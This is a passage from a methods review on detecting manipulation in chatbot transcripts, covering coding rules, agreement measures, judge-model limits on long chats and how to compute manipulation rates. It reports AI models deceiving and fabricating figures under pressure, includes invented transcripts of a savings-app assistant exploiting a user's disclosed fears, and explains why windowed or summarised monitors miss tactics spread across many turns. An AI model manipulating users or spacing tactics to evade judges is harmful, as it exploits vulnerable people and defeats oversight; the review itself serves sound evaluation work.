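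Two of Zhang and colleagues' rules would also suit manipulation. The first treats the agent as knowing the result of an action only from the next turn onwards. In a chat, this would stop a coder from linking an appeal to a worry that the user mentioned afterwards. The second has the judge note whether the agent later corrected a misleading claim. A coder could similarly mark a request that the persuader later withdrew.

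Coders need to link events as well as log them. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a small language model trained to persuade and sorts its moves into five neutral types. The model asked about the other party's concerns or priorities in roughly 80% of first turns, and its requests for a commitment peaked in the middle turns. These figures, like the timeline of strategies from Yue and colleagues, are averages over many dialogues, so they don't show whether any particular request used the answer to an earlier question.

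Logging errors also add up across a sequence. If a judge logs each event correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will log all three events of a foot-in-the-door sequence only about 73% of the time. A reviewer who checks the matched sequences can remove false matches but can't recover a sequence that went unmatched because an event was missing from the log, so the judge should log doubtful events too.

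### Two rules, run on the invented transcripts

The two invented savings chats produce almost the same log.

| Turn | Persuader's event | User's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warmth; the adviser also announces its questions and suggestions | Neutral |
| 2 | Question about sleep | Disclosure: sleeping badly |
| 3 | Question about a worry | Disclosure: fear of letting the family down |
| 4 | Warmth | Thanks |
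| 5 | Question about a goal | Disclosure: wants a cushion against losing work |
| 6 | Request: 20 dollars | Agreement |
| 7 | Request: 500 dollars | Agreement |
| 8, savings app | Request: lock the emergency fund for three years, "for your family" | Agreement |
| 8, adviser | Request: keep the emergency fund within reach, at no cost | Agreement |

A rule for foot-in-the-door needs two requests and an agreement:

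```
for each persuader request A:
    for each later persuader request B:
        if A and B ask for the same kind of thing
        and B costs more than A
        and the user agrees to A before B arrives:
            save A, the agreement and B
```

In the savings-app chat, the program saves three pairs of requests: 20 dollars and 500 dollars, 20 dollars and the fund, and 500 dollars and the fund. The pairs overlap, so the program should merge them into one sequence. The merged sequence counts as gradual escalation because it has three rising requests, with an agreement after each of the first two.

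The program also saves 20 dollars and 500 from the adviser's chat, so the innocent transcript matches the whole foot-in-the-door rule, though not the longer escalation. One more condition separates the two:

```
        and no earlier turn told the user to expect a request like B
```

The adviser promised at the start to suggest sums to set aside, so its pair no longer counts. The savings-app assistant announced nothing, so all three of its pairs still count. If it had opened with the adviser's message, only its first pair would have stopped counting, because "sums to set aside" doesn't mention a three-year lock. An announcement doesn't rule out pressure, so it is safer for the program to record the announcement and show it to the reviewer than to delete the match.

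Adaptive probing needs a question, a disclosure and a request that uses it:

```
for each persuader question Q about a fear, wish or lack:
    if the user's reply contains a disclosure D:
        for each later persuader request R:
            if R draws on D:
                save Q, D and R
```

The program can find the questions, disclosures and requests in the log, but a judge has to decide whether a request draws on a disclosure. In the savings-app chat, the final "for your family" matches the earlier worry about the family. The adviser's chat meets every condition except the last. A lenient judge might decide that it meets that one too, since keeping the fund within reach suits someone who wants a cushion against losing work.

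An extra condition again separates the chats:

```
            and R conflicts with a need the user has disclosed
```

The three-year lock conflicts with the user's need for a cushion, while the adviser's suggestion meets that need. This condition misses cases where a persuader exploits someone's fears to sell them something suitable. Researchers who want to include those cases should leave out the condition and rely on rerunning the conversation with a different worry.

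The reviewer needs only four of the sixteen messages: the question about the worry, the reply, the user's stated goal and the final request. Checking them can take less than a minute. The number of possible pairs grows quickly in longer chats, since ten requests form 45 pairs, but a program can discard most of them before anyone reads them.

### Meaning from the previous message

In the 1970s, the communication researchers Edna Rogers and Richard Farace developed relational control coding, which links messages to record how people claim or give up control of a conversation. A coder notes the form of each message, such as a question or an assertion, and how it responds to the previous message, for instance by supporting it, giving an order or changing the subject. The coder uses both to classify the message as "one-up" (a bid for control), "one-down" (acceptance of the other person's control)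 or "one-across" (neither). The coder then labels each pair of consecutive messages, so an order followed by agreement gets a different label from an order followed by a refusal.

The same words can therefore get different codes. "Let's talk about your savings" is a bid for control if the user has just described sleeping badly, but it accepts the user's lead if the user has just suggested the topic.

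*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, uses a similar rule. Before applying any other rhetorical code, its judge checks whether a reply engages with the central point of the other party's previous turn. If the reply sidesteps that point to introduce another, the judge must code it as a "pivot", unless the change of topic is natural.

These methods link neighbouring messages, so they can capture an order and the refusal that follows, but not a persuader's use of a worry that the other person mentioned nine messages earlier. Their results also depend on how researchers divide the conversation into units. A comparison of Rogers and Farace's scheme with another based on the same theory found weak act-by-act agreement, partly because they used different units.

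### More often than chance?

A rule that matches 300 sequences in 1,000 chats may be picking up coincidences. Lag sequential analysis tests for this by comparing how often one event follows another with how often it would by chance. Lag 1 is the next event, and lag 2 is the one after that. Bakeman and Gottman (1997), in *Analyzing event sequences*, assume that every event has exactly one code. If a chatbot is warm and makes a request in the same message, researchers must therefore split the message into two events or create a combined code.

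In *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues (2026) used the method on 35 therapy sessions with four clients who had alcohol or cannabis problems. They counted how often each kind of therapist utterance came directly before "change talk", in which a client speaks in favour of changing their habits.

| Therapist's utterance | Followed by change talk | Expected by chance |
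|---|---|---|
| Question about changing | 186 | 37 |
| Question about not changing | 42 | 29 |
| Neutral question | 79 | 171 |
| Affirmation, support and similar | 44 | 43 |

The expected counts assume that the kind of utterance made no difference to how clients responded. About 10.5% of all the clients' responses were change talk, and clients responded to 354 questions about changing, so the expected count of change talk after those questions is about 37 (10.5% of 354).

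A common measure of the gap is the adjusted residual, which *Cognitive Differences and the Coding Analysis of the Interaction Behavior Patterns* uses to compare innovation teams:

$$z = \frac{x - m}{\sqrt{m(1-p_G)(1-p_T)}}$$

Here *x* is the observed count, *m* is the expected count, *p<sub>G</sub>* is the share of first events that are of the given type, and *p<sub>T</sub>* is the share of following events that are of the target type. Values above about 2 are unlikely by chance, and the value for questions about changing is about 26. But the test treats every transition as independent, and these transitions came from only four people. The link is also unsurprising, since a question about quitting invites an answer about quitting. The row for affirmation and support is more informative, because change talk followed those utterances no more often than expected by chance.

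One chat is usually too short for this analysis. *A Mixed Methods Framework for Psychoanalytic Group Therapy* gives a minimum of 30 coded items, and Gosens and colleagues excluded transitions with an expected count of five or less. A 16-message chat has only 15 transitions, so researchers have to pool many chats. The pooled result describes how a chatbot tends to behave but doesn't show which users it manipulated.

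Rapport building can often precede a request by chance, because chatbots tend to repeat themselves. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) compares how often a model uses an empathy tactic after turns that used it and after turns that didn't, and finds that models keep reusing the same tactics. If a chatbot is warm in 90% of its turns, about 90% of its requests will follow a warm turn even if it never uses warmth to prepare for them.

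Fixed lags work badly for probing because one persuader may exploit a worry three messages after the user discloses it and another after thirty. *Structural analyses in the study of behavior*, a review of methods from animal research, describes a version of lag analysis that counts any occurrence within a set time window. To check a rule that compares wording, researchers can also pair each user's disclosures with requests from another user's chat. If requests containing "for your family" match other users' disclosures almost as often as the user's own, most of the matches are coincidences.

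### Agreeing on where a sequence starts and ends

Suppose two people code the savings-app chat by hand. One marks a foot-in-the-door sequence of three messages, from the request for 20 dollars to the request for 500. The other starts at the same place but marks five messages, ending with the request to lock away the fund. They disagree only about the last two messages.

A simple approach is to treat each of the sixteen messages as a separate yes-or-no decision and calculate Cohen's kappa, which comes to 0.67. But if the chat continued for another 144 messages that neither coder marked, kappa would rise to 0.74, although the coders would still disagree just as much about the sequence. Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, point out other problems with cutting a text into small pieces. If one coder marks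 a single long sequence and another marks two shorter ones that cover the same messages, they appear to agree perfectly. Missing a whole sequence can also count the same as slightly misplacing a boundary.

Krippendorff offers a version of alpha that compares whole units and ignores text that neither coder marked:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement. For two overlapping sequences with the same label, it is the number of messages that only one coder included, here 2. *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected if the sequences were placed at random. For a single pair with the same label and lengths *a* and *b*, it is (*a*² + *b*²)/(*a* + *b*), here 34/8 = 4.25, so alpha is 1 − 2/4.25, or about 0.53.

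If the second coder calls the longer sequence "gradual escalation", the three shared messages count as disagreement too. *D<sub>o</sub>* rises to 5, *D<sub>e</sub>* to 6.125, and alpha falls to about 0.18. A real study would calculate alpha over many sequences, since one pair gives very little information about the coders.

In Krippendorff's example, two coders mark nine units between them. Two pairs match exactly, two pairs overlap partly and one unit has no counterpart. Alpha is 0.488, which he says no standard would accept. It rises only to 0.515 when he ignores the labels, so most of the disagreement is about where the units are. Researchers who find this in their data should rewrite the rules for starting and ending a sequence before changing the definitions of the tactics.

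This alpha assumes that one coder's units don't overlap, but tactics often do. In the savings-app chat, the probing begins with the question about the user's worry and ends with the last request, so it overlaps the entire escalation. Researchers can calculate alpha for each tactic separately, or use the gamma measure that Mathet and colleagues designed to allow overlaps.

Neither measure is enough for sequences with gaps. Suppose one coder thinks the probing began with the question about worries, and another thinks it began with the question about sleep. The first coder's sequence consists of the worry question, its answer and the final request. The second coder's consists of the sleep question, its answer and the same request. The sequences span 11 and 13 messages and overlap on 11, so their boundaries are close, but they share only one of their five distinct members, and the coders disagree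 about what the persuader exploited. A study should therefore report agreement on the members of each sequence as well as on its boundaries.

### Reading the full history without linking the turns

In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied deception over a series of 14 tasks, with later tasks building on earlier ones. One AI model, the performer, did consulting work for an imaginary startup, and another model supervised it. Random events, such as investors threatening to withdraw funding, put the performer under pressure. It had up to three attempts at each task.

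The researchers ran each of 11 models 20 times. After every run, OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as an auditor, using the full history to label each attempt as deceptive or not. It also recorded the type and severity of any deception and quoted evidence. The share of attempts it labelled deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an early-2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Three experts labelled 155 attempts from ten runs, and the auditor's labels agreed well with theirs (kappa = 0.732).

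The auditor here reads everything, but the coding unit is a single attempt. Xu and colleagues also describe "chains of deception", in which a performer gradually drifts from its constraints and, unless the supervisor corrects it, ends up fabricating information. They present these as case studies and don't report how many they found. In one, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B cited documents from earlier tasks without saying where they came from, and the supervisor approved the work. In the next task, the model cited a figure of 33% that wasn't in the document. Xu and colleagues don't consider the first step deceptive, and the example doesn't show that it led to the second.

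The paper does compare auditors with and without the history, on four models.

| Performer | Flagged by an auditor that reads one step | Flagged by an auditor that reads the history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 31.1% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek V3, early 2025 | 70.5% | 79.3% |

The average gap is 7.1 percentage points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the deception can't be detected from a single step. That is plausible, but the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 are small enough to be due to chance. The two columns also may not cover the same steps, because the auditor without history judged only the step right after each pressure event, while the other rates match those for all attempts in the main experiment. The researchers don't report human labels for the extra flags, and some of these could be false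 alarms caused by hindsight.

It's also unclear how much hindsight the auditor had. Its prompt includes the complete history, including later steps, but the paper says in describing the comparison that the auditor read everything "up to that point". The paper also says that up to 12.6% of the extra cases involved subtle omissions or misrepresentations several turns after the event. The gap for GPT-4o is also 12.6 percentage points, so this may be the same figure described differently.

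A linking rule could make the chains countable. It might require two attempts that break the same constraint, no correction from the supervisor after the first, and a higher severity score for the second. The Qwen example would probably fail, because an unclear citation and an invented figure break different constraints.

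## What long transcripts do to a judge model

An auditor that reads an agent's full history, like the one in *LH-DECEPTION*, can catch a chain of deception only if it uses what it reads. The text usually fits into the model. A chat with 160 persuader turns, 160 replies and 50 words per message has 16,000 words, or very roughly 21,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes). Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, note that models from 2024 could already take more than 100,000 tokens at once.

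Suppose the savings-app assistant spreads its pitch over 40 turns. It asks for 20 dollars in turn 3, the user agrees, and it asks for the emergency fund in turn 38. The other 38 turns are sound budgeting advice. A judge model that receives the whole chat can still fail in four ways.

| Failure | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Not finding a turn | The judge overlooks the 20-dollar request | Ask it to quote every request |
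| Not connecting two turns | It quotes both requests but doesn't report foot-in-the-door | Give it only those two turns and the user's replies |
| Dilution | It notices the tactic but rates the chat as harmless because of the other 38 turns | Ask about the tactic and the overall rating in separate calls |
| Favouring the start or end | It misses a tactic in the middle that it would catch elsewhere | Move the same turns to another position |

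A judge that rates a conversation overall, like the one Sharma and colleagues used, can reasonably give less weight to a single instance of a tactic in a long chat. This dilution becomes a mistake when the question is whether the tactic occurred at all.

### Models that answer questions

Much of the evidence comes from models answering questions about a long text, a task that is easier to score than judging the text. The best-known early study is *Lost in the Middle* (2023) by Nelson Liu and colleagues. *Is Length Really A Liability?* by Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) summarizes its finding that models did best when the key information was at the beginning or end of a prompt and underused information in the middle.

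For simple searches, a passage's position in a long transcript can now have little effect on accuracy. *TimeStampEval* (2025) tested how accurately a model could locate a quoted passage in ten long transcripts from the US House and Senate. The model was right 99% of the time for passages in the first third, 95.4% in the middle and 97.0% in the last. But it had the exact words to look for, while a judge looking for foot-in-the-door doesn't know how the persuader phrased the small first request, or whether there was one.

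Du and colleagues tested whether a longer input lowers a model's accuracy even when the model can find the relevant passage. They took short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. To check that the model could find the facts, they separately asked it to recite the problem word for word. At the full length, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

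Distraction didn't fully explain the loss. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the essays with blank space, and again when they blocked the model from attending to the filler. Larger models did much better. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost nothing on a task that required adding three numbers from a list of 50, and Gemini improved on school maths. The researchers didn't check recitation in these larger models, so any drops in their accuracy might still come from failing to find the facts. The facts were always in one block, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well models connect two distant turns.

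Conversations may cause a different problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues found that models performed worse over several turns. They attributed this to models making wrong assumptions while the user's request was still incomplete, and then sticking to them. Neergaard and colleagues object that the conversations were all about six turns long, so the study couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of incomplete requests. A judge that reads a finished transcript all at once doesn't face quite the same situation, but one that reads in stages and keeps notes could decide early that the savings-app assistant is harmless and interpret everything afterwards on that assumption.

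Neergaard and colleagues varied conversation length directly, asking three small models 999 yes-or-no questions either immediately or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns of other conversation. Longer conversations mostly made no difference or improved the answers. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, which became less accurate and less likely to answer that it didn't know as the number of misleading turns grew. The content of the extra turns evidently mattered more than their number.

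An even longer test also found little harm. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts and then up to 200 turns, each with 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text. The models remembered the facts far better than expected. However, they had to summarise the session or answer questions about it at every turn, so they probably restated the facts many times, whereas nobody restates the 20-dollar request between turns 3 and 38.

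### Models that judge transcripts

A judge model has to work out what to look for before it can find it, so a model that answers questions well may not judge well. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judge models on pairs of conversations about the same document. In each pair, one conversation had a single flaw in one turn. A judge scored a point only if it correctly identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, so it got no credit for picking the right conversation for the wrong reason.

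Tang and colleagues rate judges and conversation pairs on one scale, as in chess. In the hardest type of pair, the flaw is failing to ask for clarification. The ratings imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, would get about 92% of typical pairs of this type completely right, and the weakest judge about 1%.

Two of the seven flaws, contradicting an earlier answer and forgetting an earlier instruction, require the judge to compare turns. Neither was among the two hardest or the two easiest. Weak judges often labelled contradictions as "evasion", perhaps because they noticed something wrong with the later turn but didn't connect it to the earlier one. But they overused that label for other flaws too, so it may have been their default.

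Tang and colleagues also had the judges score single conversations from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored clean conversations more than four points higher than flawed ones, while the gap for the three weakest judges was under one point. Those judges either missed the flaw or gave more weight to the good turns. The paper doesn't report results by transcript length, and the conversations it prints have only three rounds, so doing well on this test doesn't show that a judge can handle 40 turns.

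Research on teams of AI agents has tested judge models on longer transcripts. The judge reads the log of a failed task and names the step that caused the failure, which often comes long before the wrong answer. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) divided such logs into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and in the longest group it almost never found the exact step.

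Part of that fall is expected by chance alone, because a longer log has more steps to choose from. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same collection. The table compares their results with the random guesses that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Share of logs with the exact step identified | Short logs, about 9 steps | Long logs, about 29 steps |
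|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| Five newer models | 43–52% | 25–39% |

The models found the exact step less often in long logs, but on average they beat a random guess by about 29 percentage points in both long and shorter logs. The long logs also came from a different agent system, so length wasn't the only difference. Naming the responsible agent was mostly no harder in the long logs. The models also clearly improved on GPT-4o, which had found the exact step in at most 9% of the long logs with any single method. The newer figures are imprecise, though, because the percentages imply a sample of only 28 long logs.

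Zheng and colleagues also found signs that a judge can locate a step without reporting it. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small models. On the long logs, the classifiers picked the right step 18–29% of the time, while the models' own answers were right at most 18% of the time. Some of the gap may be because only the classifiers had learned from labelled logs.

Longer transcripts can also help. In *ObjexMT* (2025), six judges had to infer a speaker's underlying aim, and all six did better on longer dialogues, which may reveal more about that aim. But the dialogues came from several datasets of differing difficulty, so length may not have been the cause. The longest group also started at only 4,000 characters, about 700 words.

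Two other results are easy to mistake for evidence about length:

- Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on reports, stories and other texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts only 45% of the time without help and 53% with written criteria. The researchers didn't test short versions of the same texts.
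- *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that the judge monitoring a food-ordering chatbot caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed. Its instructions covered only the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation, so it may have missed many problems because nobody had told it to look for them.

### What each remedy loses

The most obvious remedy is to cut the transcript into overlapping windows and judge each one separately. With 10-turn windows that start every five turns, the 40-turn savings chat becomes seven windows, from turns 1–10 to turns 31–40. The 20-dollar request in turn 3 is only in the first window, and the emergency fund in turn 38 is only in the last. No judge sees both the small transfer and the large one, so none can report foot-in-the-door.

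More overlap wouldn't help, because no 10-turn window can hold two turns that are 35 apart. If windows of *w* turns start every *d* turns, only sequences that span up to *w* − *d* + 1 turns are certain to fit inside one. That limit is six turns here, and the savings-app sequence spans 36.

Splitting a transcript into smaller pieces makes it easier to pinpoint a single turn. On the long logs, Zhang and colleagues' judge identified the exact step slightly more often when it read step by step than when it read everything at once (7.9% against 4.4%), but it identified the responsible agent much less often (36% against 57%). Short windows therefore suit cues that fit inside one message, such as false urgency, but they also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

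A running summary is meant to carry earlier events forward. After every 10 turns, a model updates a short summary, and the judge receives it with the next 10 turns. But at turn 10, nothing suggests that a 20-dollar transfer will matter, so the model might write "The user is worried about money and has started saving", which leaves out who asked for the transfer and how much it was. The request has to stay in the summary through three updates to reach the judge at turn 38. If each update keeps it 80% of the time, it remains after all three only about half the time.

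Having another model check the summary may not solve this. *One note in three* (2026) describes tests in which judges compared AI-written medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at spotting notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports better results from a method that first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. But at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, this method still caught only about 22% of omissions, compared with 16.5% for an ordinary judge.

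A safer summariser lists every request, disclosure, agreement and refusal with its turn number, instead of choosing what matters. The summary is then the event log described earlier, and a program can pair turn 3 with turn 38 however many windows lie between them. The log leaves out anything that isn't one of the listed event types, such as a tactic that nobody anticipated.

Another remedy is to collect the evidence before reaching a verdict. Du and colleagues had a model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from that copy alone. On school maths problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most about four points on a different test, where it was already doing well.

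For the savings chat, one call could quote every request and reply, and a fresh call could judge only those quotations. This should make it easier to connect turns and reduce dilution, because most of the 38 harmless turns are gone. But as with the event log, the second call can't judge a request that the first call omits.

Telling the judge to reason about the evidence first is a weaker version, because the whole transcript stays in its input. Tang and colleagues tried four revised prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, including one that made it answer five factual questions about the flawed turn before choosing a label. None made it perform as well as the older Opus 4.6. Their conversations were short, so this doesn't rule out a benefit for long ones.

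For very long logs, *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) recommends a judge that can search the text for evidence. Such a judge could find the emergency-fund request and then search backwards for earlier ones, but only if it had inferred that there might be one or had a standing instruction to look.

Repeated readings help when a judge's mistakes are random. If one reading has a 60% chance of detecting the request in turn 3, at least one of five independent readings will detect it 99% of the time. But readings by the same model with the same prompt aren't independent, and if the model always misses small requests, repeating the reading won't help.

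It may be better to combine different kinds of reading. Zhang and colleagues used one reading of the whole log to choose the responsible agent, then went through that agent's actions step by step. This found the exact step in 12.3% of the long logs, more than either method alone, but used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading of the whole log. With 58 logs, the improvement is only a few more correct answers.

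### A planted-sequence test

None of these results tells a team how well its own judge finds manipulation in its own transcripts. The team can measure this by hiding a known sequence in harmless chats:

1. Collect harmless chats with 10, 40 and 160 persuader turns, preferably from the same chatbot and on the same subject. People should check that they contain no tactic already.
2. Insert a small request, the user's agreement and a later large request. Write several versions, so that the judge can't succeed by recognising one phrase.
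3. Vary the gap between the two requests separately from the length of the chat. For example, use gaps of 2 and 8 turns in the short chats, 2, 8 and 35 in the medium ones, and 2, 8, 35 and 150 in the long ones. Where there is room, place the sequence near the start, in the middle and near the end.
4. Make control versions with only the small request, only the large one, or neither.
5. Run the judge, and count a sequence as detected only if it names the tactic and quotes both requests.
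6. Plot the share detected against the gap, with a separate line for each chat length. Report the false alarms on the controls beside it.

If the judge detects 95% of cases with a two-turn gap in the short chats but only 60% in the long ones, the length of the chat is lowering detection, because the distance between the requests hasn't changed. If detection falls from 95% to 60% within the 160-turn chats as the gap grows, the distance is lowering it. The team can check whether the judge misses the first request or fails to connect it to the later one by asking it, in a separate call, to quote every request. The controls show whether the judge reports foot-in-the-door whenever it reads a large request.

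The example uses nine combinations of length and gap. With 100 chats for each, the test needs 900 calls plus the controls, and the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points per combination. Also comparing positions requires more chats.

The planted turns must blend in with the rest of the conversation. A request for money in a chat about recipes would be too easy to spot, and later messages mustn't contradict the agreement the team has inserted. Tang and colleagues generated whole conversations around each flaw and required the flawed turn to match the others in tone and length. Their automatic checks still rejected 379 of 1,200 pairs, so a team should write more chats than it needs.

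The model that writes the planted turns shouldn't also judge them. In *RankJudge*, GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge of conversations it had generated, but seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had generated them. Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's.

Real manipulation is probably subtler than the planted kind, so the results are probably an upper limit on detection. They also apply only to the tactic, judge and prompt that the team tested. If detection holds up at 40 turns but drops sharply at 160, the team can keep reading the shorter chats whole and use an event log for the longer ones, once it has checked that the log does better on the same planted chats.

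## From labels to manipulation rates

Once a judge model has labelled the transcripts, researchers still have to combine its labels into a rate. They usually report one of two:

- turn rate = flagged persuader turns ÷ all persuader turns
- conversation rate = flagged conversations ÷ all conversations

To calculate a manipulation rate for conversations from turn labels, researchers need a rule for when a conversation counts as flagged. CogManip uses the any-turn rule, under which one flagged turn is enough.

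If a strict coder flags only the last of the savings-app assistant's eight turns, the turn rate is 12.5% and the conversation rate is 100%. Counting the user's eight turns as well would lower the turn rate to 6.25%, so researchers have to report whose turns they counted.

When chats differ in length, researchers must also choose whether to pool all the turns or average the rates of individual chats. Suppose 90 chats have five persuader turns each and no flags, while 10 chats have 50 turns each, half of them flagged. Pooling the turns gives a turn rate of 26% (250 of 950), while averaging each chat's flagged share gives 5%. The conversation rate is 10%. The pooled figure is highest because the ten long chats supply more than half the turns.

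### What a turn rate implies about conversations

Suppose every turn has the same probability *p* of a flag, whatever happens in the other turns. A conversation with *n* persuader turns then escapes a flag with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so under the any-turn rule:

$$\text{conversation rate} = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Akbulut and colleagues found turn rates of 30.3% for a chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8% for one with only a covert goal. Over five turns, the formula converts these to conversation rates of about 84% and 37%, which reduces the ratio between the two chatbots from 3.4 to 2.3. Over 20 turns, the conversation rates would be 99.9% and 84%, and the two chatbots would look almost equally manipulative.

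Turns in a real chat are unlikely to be independent. A chatbot that has appealed to fear once may well do it again, and some users provoke more pressure than others. Without assuming independence, a turn rate only sets limits on the conversation rate. In 1,000 five-turn chats, a turn rate of 8.8% means 440 flagged turns, which could fill every turn of 88 chats or appear one at a time in 440 chats. In general, if all chats have *n* turns, the conversation rate lies between the turn rate *p* and the smaller of 1 and *np*.

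| Turn rate, five-turn chats | Flags packed into the fewest chats | Independent flags | Flags spread over the most chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | 8.8% | 37% | 44% |
| 30.3% | 30.3% | 84% | 100% |

These conversation rates are illustrations, not results of the DeepMind study. Five rounds was the minimum in that study, so many of the chats may have been longer.

A medical benchmark shows how far actual labels can depart from independence. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) gave eight models 500 scripted chats in which a user with serious symptoms plans to treat themselves and asks about medication. GPT-4o labelled each of the three replies after reading the conversation up to that point. It found unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. If the labels were independent, about 87% of conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply,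 but only 71.6% did. Some of the gap may come from pooling eight very different models, since the worst ones probably gave unsafe replies repeatedly.

### When the two rates rank models differently

Suppose researchers collect 100 ten-turn chats from each of two models. Model A has 60 chats with exactly one flagged turn each. Model B has 20 chats in which every turn is flagged and 80 with no flags.

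| | Flagged turns | Turn rate | Flagged chats | Conversation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 of 1,000 | 6% | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Model B | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 20 of 100 | 20% |

Model B's rate of manipulative turns is more than three times model A's, but model A's rate of manipulative conversations is three times model B's. Both rankings are correct because more of A's users encounter a manipulative message, while each user B manipulates encounters ten.

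Jamil and Schmitt found a milder reversal in a related comparison. They ranked the models by how often the first reply was unsafe, and then by how often a conversation that started safely became unsafe later. Four of the 28 pairs of models changed order between the two rankings.

Chat length can also change a ranking. If flags are independent and the turn rate is 8.8%, the conversation rate is 37% for five-turn chats and 60% for ten-turn chats. A chatbot that keeps people talking therefore gets a higher conversation rate without manipulating more often per turn. Researchers can compare models on the same number of turns, such as the first five of every chat. In the savings-app chat, however, this would leave out all three requests for money.

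### False alarms in long chats

The any-turn rule also makes the judge more likely to wrongly flag longer conversations. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of clean turns and its errors are independent, it will flag 18% of clean ten-turn chats and 55% of clean forty-turn chats. Someone comparing those groups might wrongly conclude that the chatbot becomes manipulative in long conversations.

Requiring two flagged turns helps a lot in short chats. The share of clean chats that the judge wrongly flags falls to 1.6% for ten-turn chats and 19% for forty-turn chats. But this rule would also clear all of model A's chats, including any whose single flagged turn was a serious threat.

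### OpenAI's study of emotional use

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, had to deal with this problem. It used 25 classifiers, each a question put to a language model, to look for emotional cues in chats. None of the classifiers measures manipulation, though the one that checks whether the chatbot makes clingy demands on the user comes close.

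Five classifiers check a whole conversation for a broad theme, such as loneliness or dependence. The other 20 check for specific cues, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey", and run only if a related broad classifier has detected its theme. This avoids many calls, but a cue goes unrecorded whenever the related broad classifiers miss the theme.

Phang and colleagues used two different units for the specific cues:

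- In a 28-day trial that 981 people completed, the classifiers labelled each message, or each message with its reply, and could read the earlier messages for context. One positive label then counted for the whole conversation.
- In data from ordinary ChatGPT use, covering more than 3 million conversations, each classifier judged the whole conversation in a single query.

Equal rates in the trial and the platform data would therefore not mean that the cue was equally common in both. In a companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same classifiers to the same trial but reported results by message instead of by conversation.

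Phang and colleagues warn that the any-turn rule can produce more false positives in long conversations. In Appendix A.3 of their paper, they adjust for this by replacing the yes-or-no result with a score. They choose a number *K* as the length of a standard conversation. For a conversation with *N* labels, *m* of them positive, the score is the chance that *K* labels drawn at random would include at least one positive:

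$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

With *K* = 10, a conversation with 10 labels, one of them positive, scores 1. A conversation with 40 labels, one of them positive, scores 0.25, because the positive label has a 10-in-40 chance of being drawn. Conversations with fewer than *K* labels keep their original score of 0 or 1.

For the judge that wrongly flags 2% of clean turns, this adjustment lowers the average score of clean forty-turn chats from 0.55 to 0.18, the same as for ten-turn chats. It removes the effect of length but leaves the false alarms a ten-turn chat would have. It also treats correct and incorrect labels alike, so a single real threat in a forty-turn chat scores only 0.25.

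When Phang and colleagues applied the adjustment to the trial, the overall pattern across light and heavy users stayed similar, but the heaviest users scored relatively lower. They attribute this to heavy users' longer conversations. The drop doesn't show how many of the original labels were wrong, because longer conversations can also contain more real cues. The paper's main results use the unadjusted scores.

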